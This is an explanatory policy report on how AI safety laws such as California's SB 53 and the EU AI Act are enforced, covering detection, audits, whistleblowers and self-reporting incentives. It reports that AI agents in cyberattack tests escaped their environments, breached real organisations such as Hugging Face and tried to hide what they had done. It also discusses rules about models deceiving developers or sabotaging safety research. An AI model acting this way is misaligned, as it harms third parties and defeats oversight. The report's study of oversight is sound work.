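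Price-fixing is in some ways the closest parallel to a race to release AI models, because in both a few senior people can make a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars to their company. The limited evidence that prison deters cartels is therefore relevant to executives who fake a safety test or knowingly cancel one that the law requires. It is much less relevant to carelessness, because price-fixing is deliberate.

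The British experience suggests that a large AI developer would be hard to convict. The $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws is several times the turnover of the largest company convicted of corporate manslaughter by 2021. American prosecutors wouldn't normally have to prove that senior managers were involved, but they would still face a well-funded defence and complicated evidence.

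PG&E's criminal fines were small partly because of legal limits, which legislators could raise, and partly because of prosecutors' choices. If legislators based the maximum fine on turnover, as the EU does, courts would also avoid the kind of calculation that the judge in the San Bruno case found too complicated.

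## Can regulators find breaches and bring cases?

A regulator has to learn about a breach before it can prove it, which is difficult if the developer keeps quiet. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and no penalty, settlement or lawsuit under it is publicly known. Legislators can't tell whether that is because every developer has obeyed the law. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

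### From breach to sanction

Suppose again that a developer skips the biological-weapons test it promised in its framework. It pays a penalty only if the case gets through five stages. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to cases that have passed the earlier stages.

| Stage | What the authority needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A report, tip, audit or public document that reveals the breach | 20% |
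| Investigation | The power to demand records, and staff who understand them | 70% |
| Decision to proceed | Enough time, money and political support | 70% |
| Proof | Evidence that meets the legal standard | 80% |
| Appeal | A judgment that a higher court will uphold | 90% |

Multiplying these gives about a 7% chance that the developer pays. In the earlier example, the developer gained $50 million from an early release and risked an EU fine of up to $600 million. At 7%, the expected fine is at most $42 million, so the early release is still profitable. If the regulator won every trial and appeal, the chance of a fine would rise to about 10%, while doubling the chance of detection would raise it to 14%.

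### How a breach comes to light

Victims sometimes notice an attack, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, when it stopped the attack by itself, according to KQED. But when a developer skips a test, there is no victim to report it.

Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

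*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm, from bodily injury to catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition would be the hardest to meet. New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way.

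Even when a company must report an incident, the report may give the state little information. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. An investigator would also want to know how the test environment worked, what warnings the company had, and how long it took to respond. OpenAI, which opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

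### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that drew on OpenAI's own documents. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

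OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown that ability in tests, and that its internal experts agreed. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model.

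Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. That criticism is fair, since OpenAI wrote both documents and chose the release date.

California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official outcome is publicly known as of December 2026. If the state did investigate, the most useful evidence would be what OpenAI's staff wrote before the release. Emails in which they treated the safeguards as mandatory would make the later clarification look like an excuse, while evidence that they had long held the narrower reading would support the company.

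California may have only one year to sue for penalties under SB 53. That is the state's general limit for suing over a statutory penalty owed to it, and SB 53's penalty clause doesn't set a longer one. If that limit applies, it could expire in February 2027. The Attorney General might still have four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers business practices that break other laws.

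### What the enforcers have to work with

Six authorities would handle most enforcement of safety commitments in the United States and the EU. There is little public information about how many of their staff work on frontier AI, and the totals below cover much more than AI safety.

| Authority | Main powers | Staff and funding | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Subpoenas and civil lawsuits | Announced plans in 2025 to hire AI specialists | Suing OpenAI, but not under SB 53 |
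| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives and reviews reports; cannot penalise | Handles AI reports alongside its emergency work | First annual report on incidents due from January 2027 |
| New York's new office | Registration, rules and daily penalties | Developers pay its costs | Main duties under the RAISE Act start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Demands for information, tests of models and, through the Commission, fines | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
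| Federal Trade Commission | Civil subpoenas, lawsuits and orders | Asked Congress to fund about 1,100 staff for 2026 | Investigating several AI companies |
| US Justice Department | Grand juries, search warrants and prosecutions | Large, but responsible for all federal crime | No publicly known charge against a developer over a safety commitment |

California seems to recognise that it needs more expertise. The law firm Jenner & Block's alert *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) said that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Bonta later told Reuters about a programme for AI oversight and accountability, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

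Regulators need technical skill because an official who misunderstands an incident will ask for the wrong evidence. For example, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. But OpenAI was testing the model internally, so a request for records of a public launch would find nothing.

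The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through outside experts, and examine its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a dangerous model. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services any power to test a model or make a developer answer further questions.

Outsiders may not learn when the Commission uses these powers. The AI Act doesn't require it to publish its requests for information, so it could have sent some since August without announcing them. Finishing a case by December would have been surprisingly fast, given the steps the Commission must complete before it can impose a fine.

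The Justice Department, by contrast, can compel people to provide evidence, but its prosecutors would have to rely on general offences such as fraud.

### What happened when California asked for documents

California moved quickly over the Hugging Face attack, suing on 16 November 2026, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Attorney General Bonta first opened an investigation, and his office served a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the inquiry also covered other cybersecurity incidents.

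Getting evidence was harder. In early October, OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). But the California Attorney General says in the complaint that the company supplied only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to.

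A company can object to a subpoena, and a judge may then have to decide what it must hand over. A state can also get evidence by suing, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. California wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state calls risky, and to require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

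Whether a regulator brings a case also depends on cost. A contested case about how an AI model behaved could easily require more than $1 million of lawyers' and experts' time, and $1 million is the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. An attorney general with a limited budget has good reason to prefer laws that offer larger penalties or stronger court orders.

Developers can also challenge the law itself in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, warns that other developers could use these arguments against future transparency rules. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused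 in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. The decision is encouraging for SB 53, but it isn't a final ruling on either law.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

An outside auditor can look for breaches before anyone complains. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and independent verification organisations could do similar work. For instance, an auditor could check the test records in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and say whether the framework was too vague to apply.

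How much an auditor finds depends on access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents. Their report was valuable, but Mission Local noted that it covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would need to understand both to judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

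A legal right to see the records would solve part of this problem, but an auditor who wants the developer's business next year would still have a reason to be lenient. Illinois's rules on auditors' independence don't remove that reason, because the developer hires its own auditor.

There is good evidence that this arrangement matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their measurements.

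Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment made three changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Judging an AI safety test is also less exact than measuring pollution. But legislators could copy all three changes fairly cheaply by charging developers a fee and letting the state assign the auditors.

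The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the July 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. If only three firms can assess a frontier model, and two of them already advise the developer, assigning auditors at random won't achieve much.

### Employees who report breaches

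Employees can reveal what an annual audit would miss, such as an instruction to stop recording failed tests. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company and monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

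The whistleblower protection has gaps. Legislators removed contractors from it before the bill passed, although a contractor who runs safety tests may see as much as an employee. It also doesn't cover an engineer outside the safety team. California's general whistleblower law does protect any employee who reasonably believes the company is breaking the law and tells the government, but it is less useful when the company's conduct is dangerous and breaks no rule.

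SB 53 doesn't offer a reward for information, though rewards do seem to help expose fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act often lets a whistleblower keep part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, against 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though other differences between healthcare and those industries may explain part of it.

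The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career. If legislators added such a reward, larger penalties would therefore help regulators detect breaches as well as deter them.

California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen's guide *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). This will give the public some idea of how often people use these channels.

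### Civil and criminal cases

Civil and criminal cases both begin with compulsory demands for evidence. In a federal criminal investigation, prosecutors usually work through a grand jury, a group of 16 to 23 citizens that can demand documents and testimony in secret. The grand jury can charge someone with a serious crime only if at least 12 members find probable cause. Prosecutors can also ask a judge for a search warrant, which is useful if they fear that a company will delete its logs.

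A company can't withhold documents on the grounds that they incriminate it, but an individual can refuse to give self-incriminating testimony. A civil court can often treat that refusal as a sign that the answer would have been damaging, but a criminal jury can't. Because grand jury evidence is secret, a civil regulator usually needs a court order to use it, so the regulator and prosecutors may each have to collect some of the same evidence.

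Some federal agencies once had a quicker way to impose civil penalties, through their own judges, but the Supreme Court restricted it in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had ordered hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm to pay $300,000 for securities fraud after a hearing before one of its judges. The Court ruled 6–3 that a defendant has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud, because those penalties are meant to punish and the claim resembles common-law fraud.

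A new federal AI agency that fined developers for false safety statements would probably face the same objection. The agency could avoid the objection by suing in court, but that takes longer and may require jurors to follow disputes about how to test a model. The ruling rests on the Seventh Amendment, which doesn't bind state courts, so it shouldn't directly stop New York's office from imposing its $1,000 daily penalties. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, so a judge will probably decide that part of the case against OpenAI.

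Civil and criminal cases are both slow. California's regulator penalised PG&E more than four years after the San Bruno explosion, and a jury convicted the company 16 months after that. Appeals can add much more time. The European Commission's competition case against Google over its shopping service lasted 14 years, long enough for an AI developer to release dozens of models. The Commission opened the case in 2010, fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024.

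Settlements save time. The FTC began investigating Facebook's privacy practices in March 2018 and announced a $5 billion settlement in July 2019, with new controls over how the company handled personal data. But Facebook didn't admit wrongdoing, and two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because they wanted a fuller investigation of Facebook's executives.

An early settlement under SB 53 would also leave developers unsure what the duty to follow a framework requires, because no court has yet interpreted it. If OpenAI had paid $500,000 over GPT-5.3-Codex without admitting anything, other developers still wouldn't know whether a company can clarify an ambiguous promise on the day it releases a model. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the facts and their reading of the law with each settlement.

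### Politics and several enforcers

Prosecutors choose which cases to bring. Most American states elect their attorney general, and suing an unpopular AI company can bring an elected official useful publicity. The title of the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, for example, names him and presents the lawsuit as a national first.

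Officials also have reasons not to bring cases. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department, which would handle any federal prosecution of a developer, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

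A chip export case shows why people worry that companies can influence enforcement. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. The sequence of events doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the decision, but outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

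The usual reply is that having several independent enforcers makes it harder for one politician to protect or persecute a company. Enforcement of consumer law supports this, since attorneys general from both parties have acted against OpenAI while the federal government favoured voluntary commitments. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats gained attorney general offices in states including Iowa and Kansas, both of which are suing OpenAI. If the new officials continue their predecessors' lawsuits, those cases will be harder to dismiss as partisan.

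The reply is much weaker for the AI safety laws. If California's Attorney General ignores a breach of SB 53, no other enforcer can seek the penalty. Legislators could let a second official, such as a city attorney, bring a case after a fixed period of inaction, but this would increase the risk of weak or duplicate lawsuits.

A developer that believes it is a political target has little legal protection. OpenAI says that California's lawsuit appears to single it out, but the law generally lets an enforcer pursue one offender among many. To defeat a criminal charge as selective prosecution, a defendant must show that prosecutors spared others in a similar position and charged the defendant for an improper reason, such as religion or political speech. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court also made it hard for defendants to obtain evidence for such a claim.

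Publishing the reasons for not acting would help more. The FTC sometimes releases a letter when it closes an investigation without taking action. If California's Attorney General has looked into GPT-5.3-Codex and accepted OpenAI's reading of its own framework, a similar letter would let the Midas Project challenge the reasoning and help other developers understand what the state expects.

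## Does the threat of punishment discourage reporting?

Punishment discourages reporting when a company or employee would probably escape it by keeping quiet. A regulator that depends on developers to report their own incidents therefore has to ensure that both the company and the employees who know what happened would be worse off staying silent than reporting.

### When a company is better off confessing

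Suppose a developer has broken a rule that carries a $10 million fine, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. (The figures in this example and the next are assumed.) Staying silent would cost the developer $2 million on average. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a regulator can get companies to report their own breaches by charging those that do $2 million or slightly less. The developer accepts because silence would cost at least as much on average.

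The offer doesn't weaken deterrence, because a developer considering a breach still expects to lose about $2 million, whether or not it plans to confess. The regulator saves the cost of finding the breach, and the developer faces a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

The deal works only if reporting costs the developer no more than $2 million in total, and the fine may be the smaller part of that cost. If news of the breach would also bring $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales, the developer loses at least $5 million by reporting. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of losing both the fine and the $5 million, which is an average loss of $3 million. To persuade it to report, the regulator would have to waive the fine for reporting completely and also raise the fine for silence to $20 million.

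Waiving all penalties for companies that report themselves could make breaches profitable. The developer in the earlier example could skip its biological-weapons test, earn $50 million from an early release, then report itself and keep the money.

### How monitoring can raise a company's fines

A company can report only the problems it knows about, and looking for them can increase its fines. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that monitoring employees lowers a company's fines by preventing some breaches, but also raises them by producing the logs, emails and witnesses that investigators need to prove the breaches that still occur.

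| | Breaches | Chance of detecting each | Fine for each | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 20% | $1 million | $2 million |
| Monitoring | 6 | 60% | $1 million | $3.6 million |
| Monitoring and reporting, with the fine cut to a third | 6 | 60% | $0.33 million | $1.2 million |

In this example, monitoring prevents four breaches but adds $1.6 million to the company's fines, on top of the cost of the monitoring itself. Larger fines make the problem worse. At $10 million per breach, the company that monitors would pay $16 million more in fines than the one that doesn't.

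Whether monitoring reduces a company's fines depends on how much it raises the chance of detection and how many breaches it prevents. In this example it triples the chance of detection, so it would reduce the fines only if it prevented more than two-thirds of the breaches. Legislators can avoid this problem by cutting the fine for companies that monitor and report. If the fine is cut to a third here, monitoring saves the company $800,000 in fines. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares several such systems with the usual American rule on employees' wrongdoing, which gives a company no credit for trying to prevent it. The paper generally favours systems that reward monitoring and reporting.

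An AI developer faces the same problem with its agents. If it records everything they do, it will have a list of every time they got out of control, whereas a developer that records little will have no such list to hand over. California is already using OpenAI's own count of such incidents against it in court. The state has good reason to do so, but other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count these incidents.

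### The employee who knows

Both models treat the company as if it were one person. In practice, the company gets the discount and an employee has the information.

If the engineer who switched off a network filter during a hacking test tells his managers, the company can report promptly and might save several million dollars. But he may lose his job, and if disabling a safeguard is a crime, he may be prosecuted with the evidence he supplied. Unless somebody else is likely to find out, his safest course is to switch the filter back on and say nothing. The company then never learns that it has anything to report, so the regulator's discount for prompt reporting has no effect.

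More severe personal penalties discourage reporting further, since they give the engineer more to lose by speaking while the
company's penalty reduction for reporting stays the same. He may also doubt that the company will protect him. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) explains the development of corporate criminal law in terms of companies and their agents shifting the risk of liability between them.

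One solution is to offer leniency to employees who report, as well as to companies. The economists Angelucci and Han note that company schemes often protect the employees involved too, but that schemes rarely let employees report for themselves. Some of the oldest schemes that do are in aviation.

### What happened when pilots could report safely

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else.

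From 1968 until 31 December 1971, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, gave immunity to people who reported near collisions in the air, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972). After the TWA crash it started a broader programme, which NASA began running in 1976 because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that couldn't suspend their licences.

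FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. NASA removes the names from each report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
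- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit for the job.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

People can safely report honest mistakes, but not deliberate violations, to NASA's aviation safety reporting system. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued over 8,150 safety alerts. Those totals don't show how many people would have reported without the protection, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports.

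Denmark provides a better comparison, because its rules changed twice in a few years. In 1997 a freedom-of-information request forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level (Christensen, 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). Parliament then voted unanimously for a new system, which began in 2001.

The Danish law required pilots, air traffic controllers and some others to report safety incidents, and they risked a fine if they didn't. Anyone who reported within 72 hours was safe from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, or drug or alcohol abuse. The law also made it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) notes that employers could still retrain controllers or remove them from duty if safety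 required it, but not as a punishment.

Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. Most of the increase came from minor events. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The number of these incidents is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of them. Reports of flight incidents, a separate category, rose by more than 75%, according to the Danish authorities' ICAO paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

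The Danish figures can't isolate the effect of immunity, because the duty to report, the fine for not reporting and the promise of secrecy were introduced at the same time. The fall in 1998 suggests that secrecy mattered a great deal. The reports also seem to have been useful. They revealed that private pilots were straying onto runways at one airport with a complicated layout, and the authority ran a safety campaign. By Christensen's count, such incidents fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006.

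Legislators can't copy all of this for AI. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders, so removing a name from a report made its author hard to identify. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and anyone who read an anonymous account of hundreds of AI agents attacking another company would guess which developer was involved. Aviation's immunity also protects individuals who make mistakes and rarely gain much from them, whereas a company that skips a test to launch early may gain a lot.

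### Leniency for cartels and companies

Competition authorities offer leniency to companies that broke the law on purpose. Under a policy the US Justice Department adopted in 1993, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation begins avoids prosecution. The policy also protects the company's employees if they admit their part and cooperate, which deals with the engineer's problem.

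In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller estimated that the 1993 policy raised the detection rate for cartels by 62% and cut their formation rate by 59%. Nobody can observe undetected cartels, so these figures rely on a model of how cartels behave. The number of cases rose just after the policy began and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if the policy had these effects.

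Leniency works well against cartels because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that skips a safety test has no accomplice who might confess, but an employee or a victim may still expose it. For example, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it on 16 July 2026, which left OpenAI little chance of keeping its role quiet for long.

The Justice Department has since extended a similar approach to nearly all corporate crime, though cartels stay under their own programme. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that, under a policy announced on 10 March 2026, companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much smaller penalties. The department also won't impose an outside monitor on a company that reports itself and cooperates fully. To be sure of avoiding charges, a company must disclose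 everything, cooperate, fix the problem promptly and have no aggravating factors, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*.

The policy would help a developer that discovered its staff had lied to federal officials about a test. It covers only criminal matters, though, so it wouldn't reduce a civil penalty under SB 53. It also protects the company rather than the people involved, and cooperating with prosecutors normally includes identifying those people. AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* adds that the policy's whistleblower rules pressure companies to investigate and decide quickly whether to report. It is too early to tell whether the policy has led more companies to report their own misconduct.

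### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Hiding an incident can be more dangerous than the incident itself, as it was for Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. In November 2016 he testified to the FTC, which was investigating an earlier data breach at Uber. Ten days later he learned that hackers had stolen data on about 57 million passengers and drivers.

Sullivan didn't tell the FTC about the breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who find security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The company's new management revealed the breach a year later and fired Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a serious crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

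Sullivan was charged with covering up the Uber breach, not with failing to prevent it. If he had reported it promptly, he would almost certainly not have faced charges, so the case gives other security officers a reason to report. But Uber itself avoided prosecution by admitting the cover-up and helping prosecutors with their case against Sullivan.

Many security officers found the case alarming. In annual surveys by the security company Proofpoint, 62% said they worried about personal liability in 2023 and 66% in 2024. By the second survey, the SEC had also sued the security chief of the software company SolarWinds over misleading statements (it dropped the suit in 2025), so the figures don't isolate the effect of Sullivan's conviction. The surveys also measured worry rather than conduct, and no published study seems to have tested whether security officers now report more breaches, write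 less down or avoid the job.

### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, differ considerably on what a company must report and how quickly.

| | California SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Three kinds of actual harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model |
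| First report | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Later reports | The developer may amend its report | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Main contents | The date, a short description and why the incident qualifies | The chain of events, the harm, the company's response and the underlying cause |
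| Who can see it | State and federal officials, but not the public | The EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| Can the authorities use it to penalise the developer? | Yes | Yes |

The code's deadlines are more sensible for fast-moving incidents. Under a 15-day limit, officials could learn of an attack like the one on Hugging Face long after it had ended. New York will require reports within 72 hours. The federal FRONTIER Act would set the same deadline and would require some incidents to be reported even if they caused no harm, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains.

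Neither EU nor California law guarantees a developer a smaller penalty for reporting its own failure. The EU AI Act's article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't mention self-reporting, although the European Commission could probably take it into account anyway. For other kinds of AI system, the Act directs national authorities, when setting fines, to consider whether the company reported the infringement itself. California keeps reports from the public, which should reduce the fear of publicity that halved Denmark's reports. But officials can pass the reports to other state agencies, and the confidentiality doesn't protect developers from the Attorney General.

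### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July 2026 that the state laws arguably didn't require a report. Because the attack caused none of the listed harms, it had to meet all three conditions for deceptive models:

- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls.** The agents may have done so, but they may also have been using every available means to solve the task. At the time, the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
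- **This happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably qualified. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could carry out cyberattacks in a controlled environment, not whether they would deceive the company or attack a real business.
- **It demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.** This was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody, caused limited financial loss and was a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the laws have in mind.

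Investigators later reported that the agents had tried to hide what they had done, which helps show that the first condition was met. This evidence doesn't settle whether the third was met, and California's emergency office considered the attack to be below the threshold.

Europe's rules may have had a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the attack might fit only one part of the Act's definition, "serious harm to property", and that property here seems to mean physical objects. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, but a company could dispute whether the code can extend the Act's definition.

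Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the state laws require a report only if a model has deceived its developer or become more dangerous, even though officials need the report to judge whether either has happened. They propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. A company could send a brief notice during the emergency and a full account later.

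They also warn that a reporting duty can discourage a developer from looking for danger. If a company must report whatever its risk assessments find, but no rule says how thorough the assessments must be, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker ones. This is the same problem Arlen identified, and it is a strong argument for requiring minimum tests alongside any duty to report the results. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports of less serious problems. This would reduce the harm a company does itself by reporting honestly, though it may not hide companies' identities well in such a small industry.

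### Why developers disclosed incidents anyway

OpenAI published its account on 21 July 2026, five days after Hugging Face described the attack without naming a culprit. KQED reported that Hugging Face had found more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI's staff revealed more at a security conference in Las Vegas in August, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic followed on 30 July, saying that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Meta also disclosed a similar escape within days of OpenAI's announcement, and that none of these incidents triggered California's law.

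The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other two. Once developers knew what to look for, they had reason to check their own records, and admitting an escape is less embarrassing when a rival has just admitted a worse one. The months between Anthropic's first incident and its announcement are harder to interpret. If the company hadn't noticed the breaches earlier, the problem was its monitoring. A reporting deadline wouldn't have fixed that, because deadlines run from discovery.

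These disclosures show that developers will sometimes report incidents without a legal duty to do so, but they are weak evidence that voluntary reporting is enough. OpenAI's came after a victim had already raised the problem, and the others came when the whole industry was under scrutiny. Nobody knows how many incidents that drew less attention have stayed secret.

Disclosure also came before most of the investigations and lawsuits that OpenAI now faces. Arnold and Llerena had warned that, while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that disclose the most will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Knowing what happened to OpenAI, the next developer to discover an escape may be less willing to report it.

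### Protecting employees who speak up

Whistleblower laws reduce the risk of reporting for some employees. Under SB 53, a safety employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that reporting more likely than not contributed to it. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, also requires employers to justify any harmful treatment of someone who reported. Unlike SB 53, it covers contractors.

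These laws protect employees from their employer but not from a prosecutor. The evaluator who noticed strange internet traffic during the hacking test would benefit, since she had done nothing wrong. The engineer who turned off the filter knows the most about that breach, but by reporting it he would still be admitting that he committed it. He would need protection like that given to pilots, which would cover him if he had forgotten to turn the filter back on, but probably not if he had disabled it knowing the danger.

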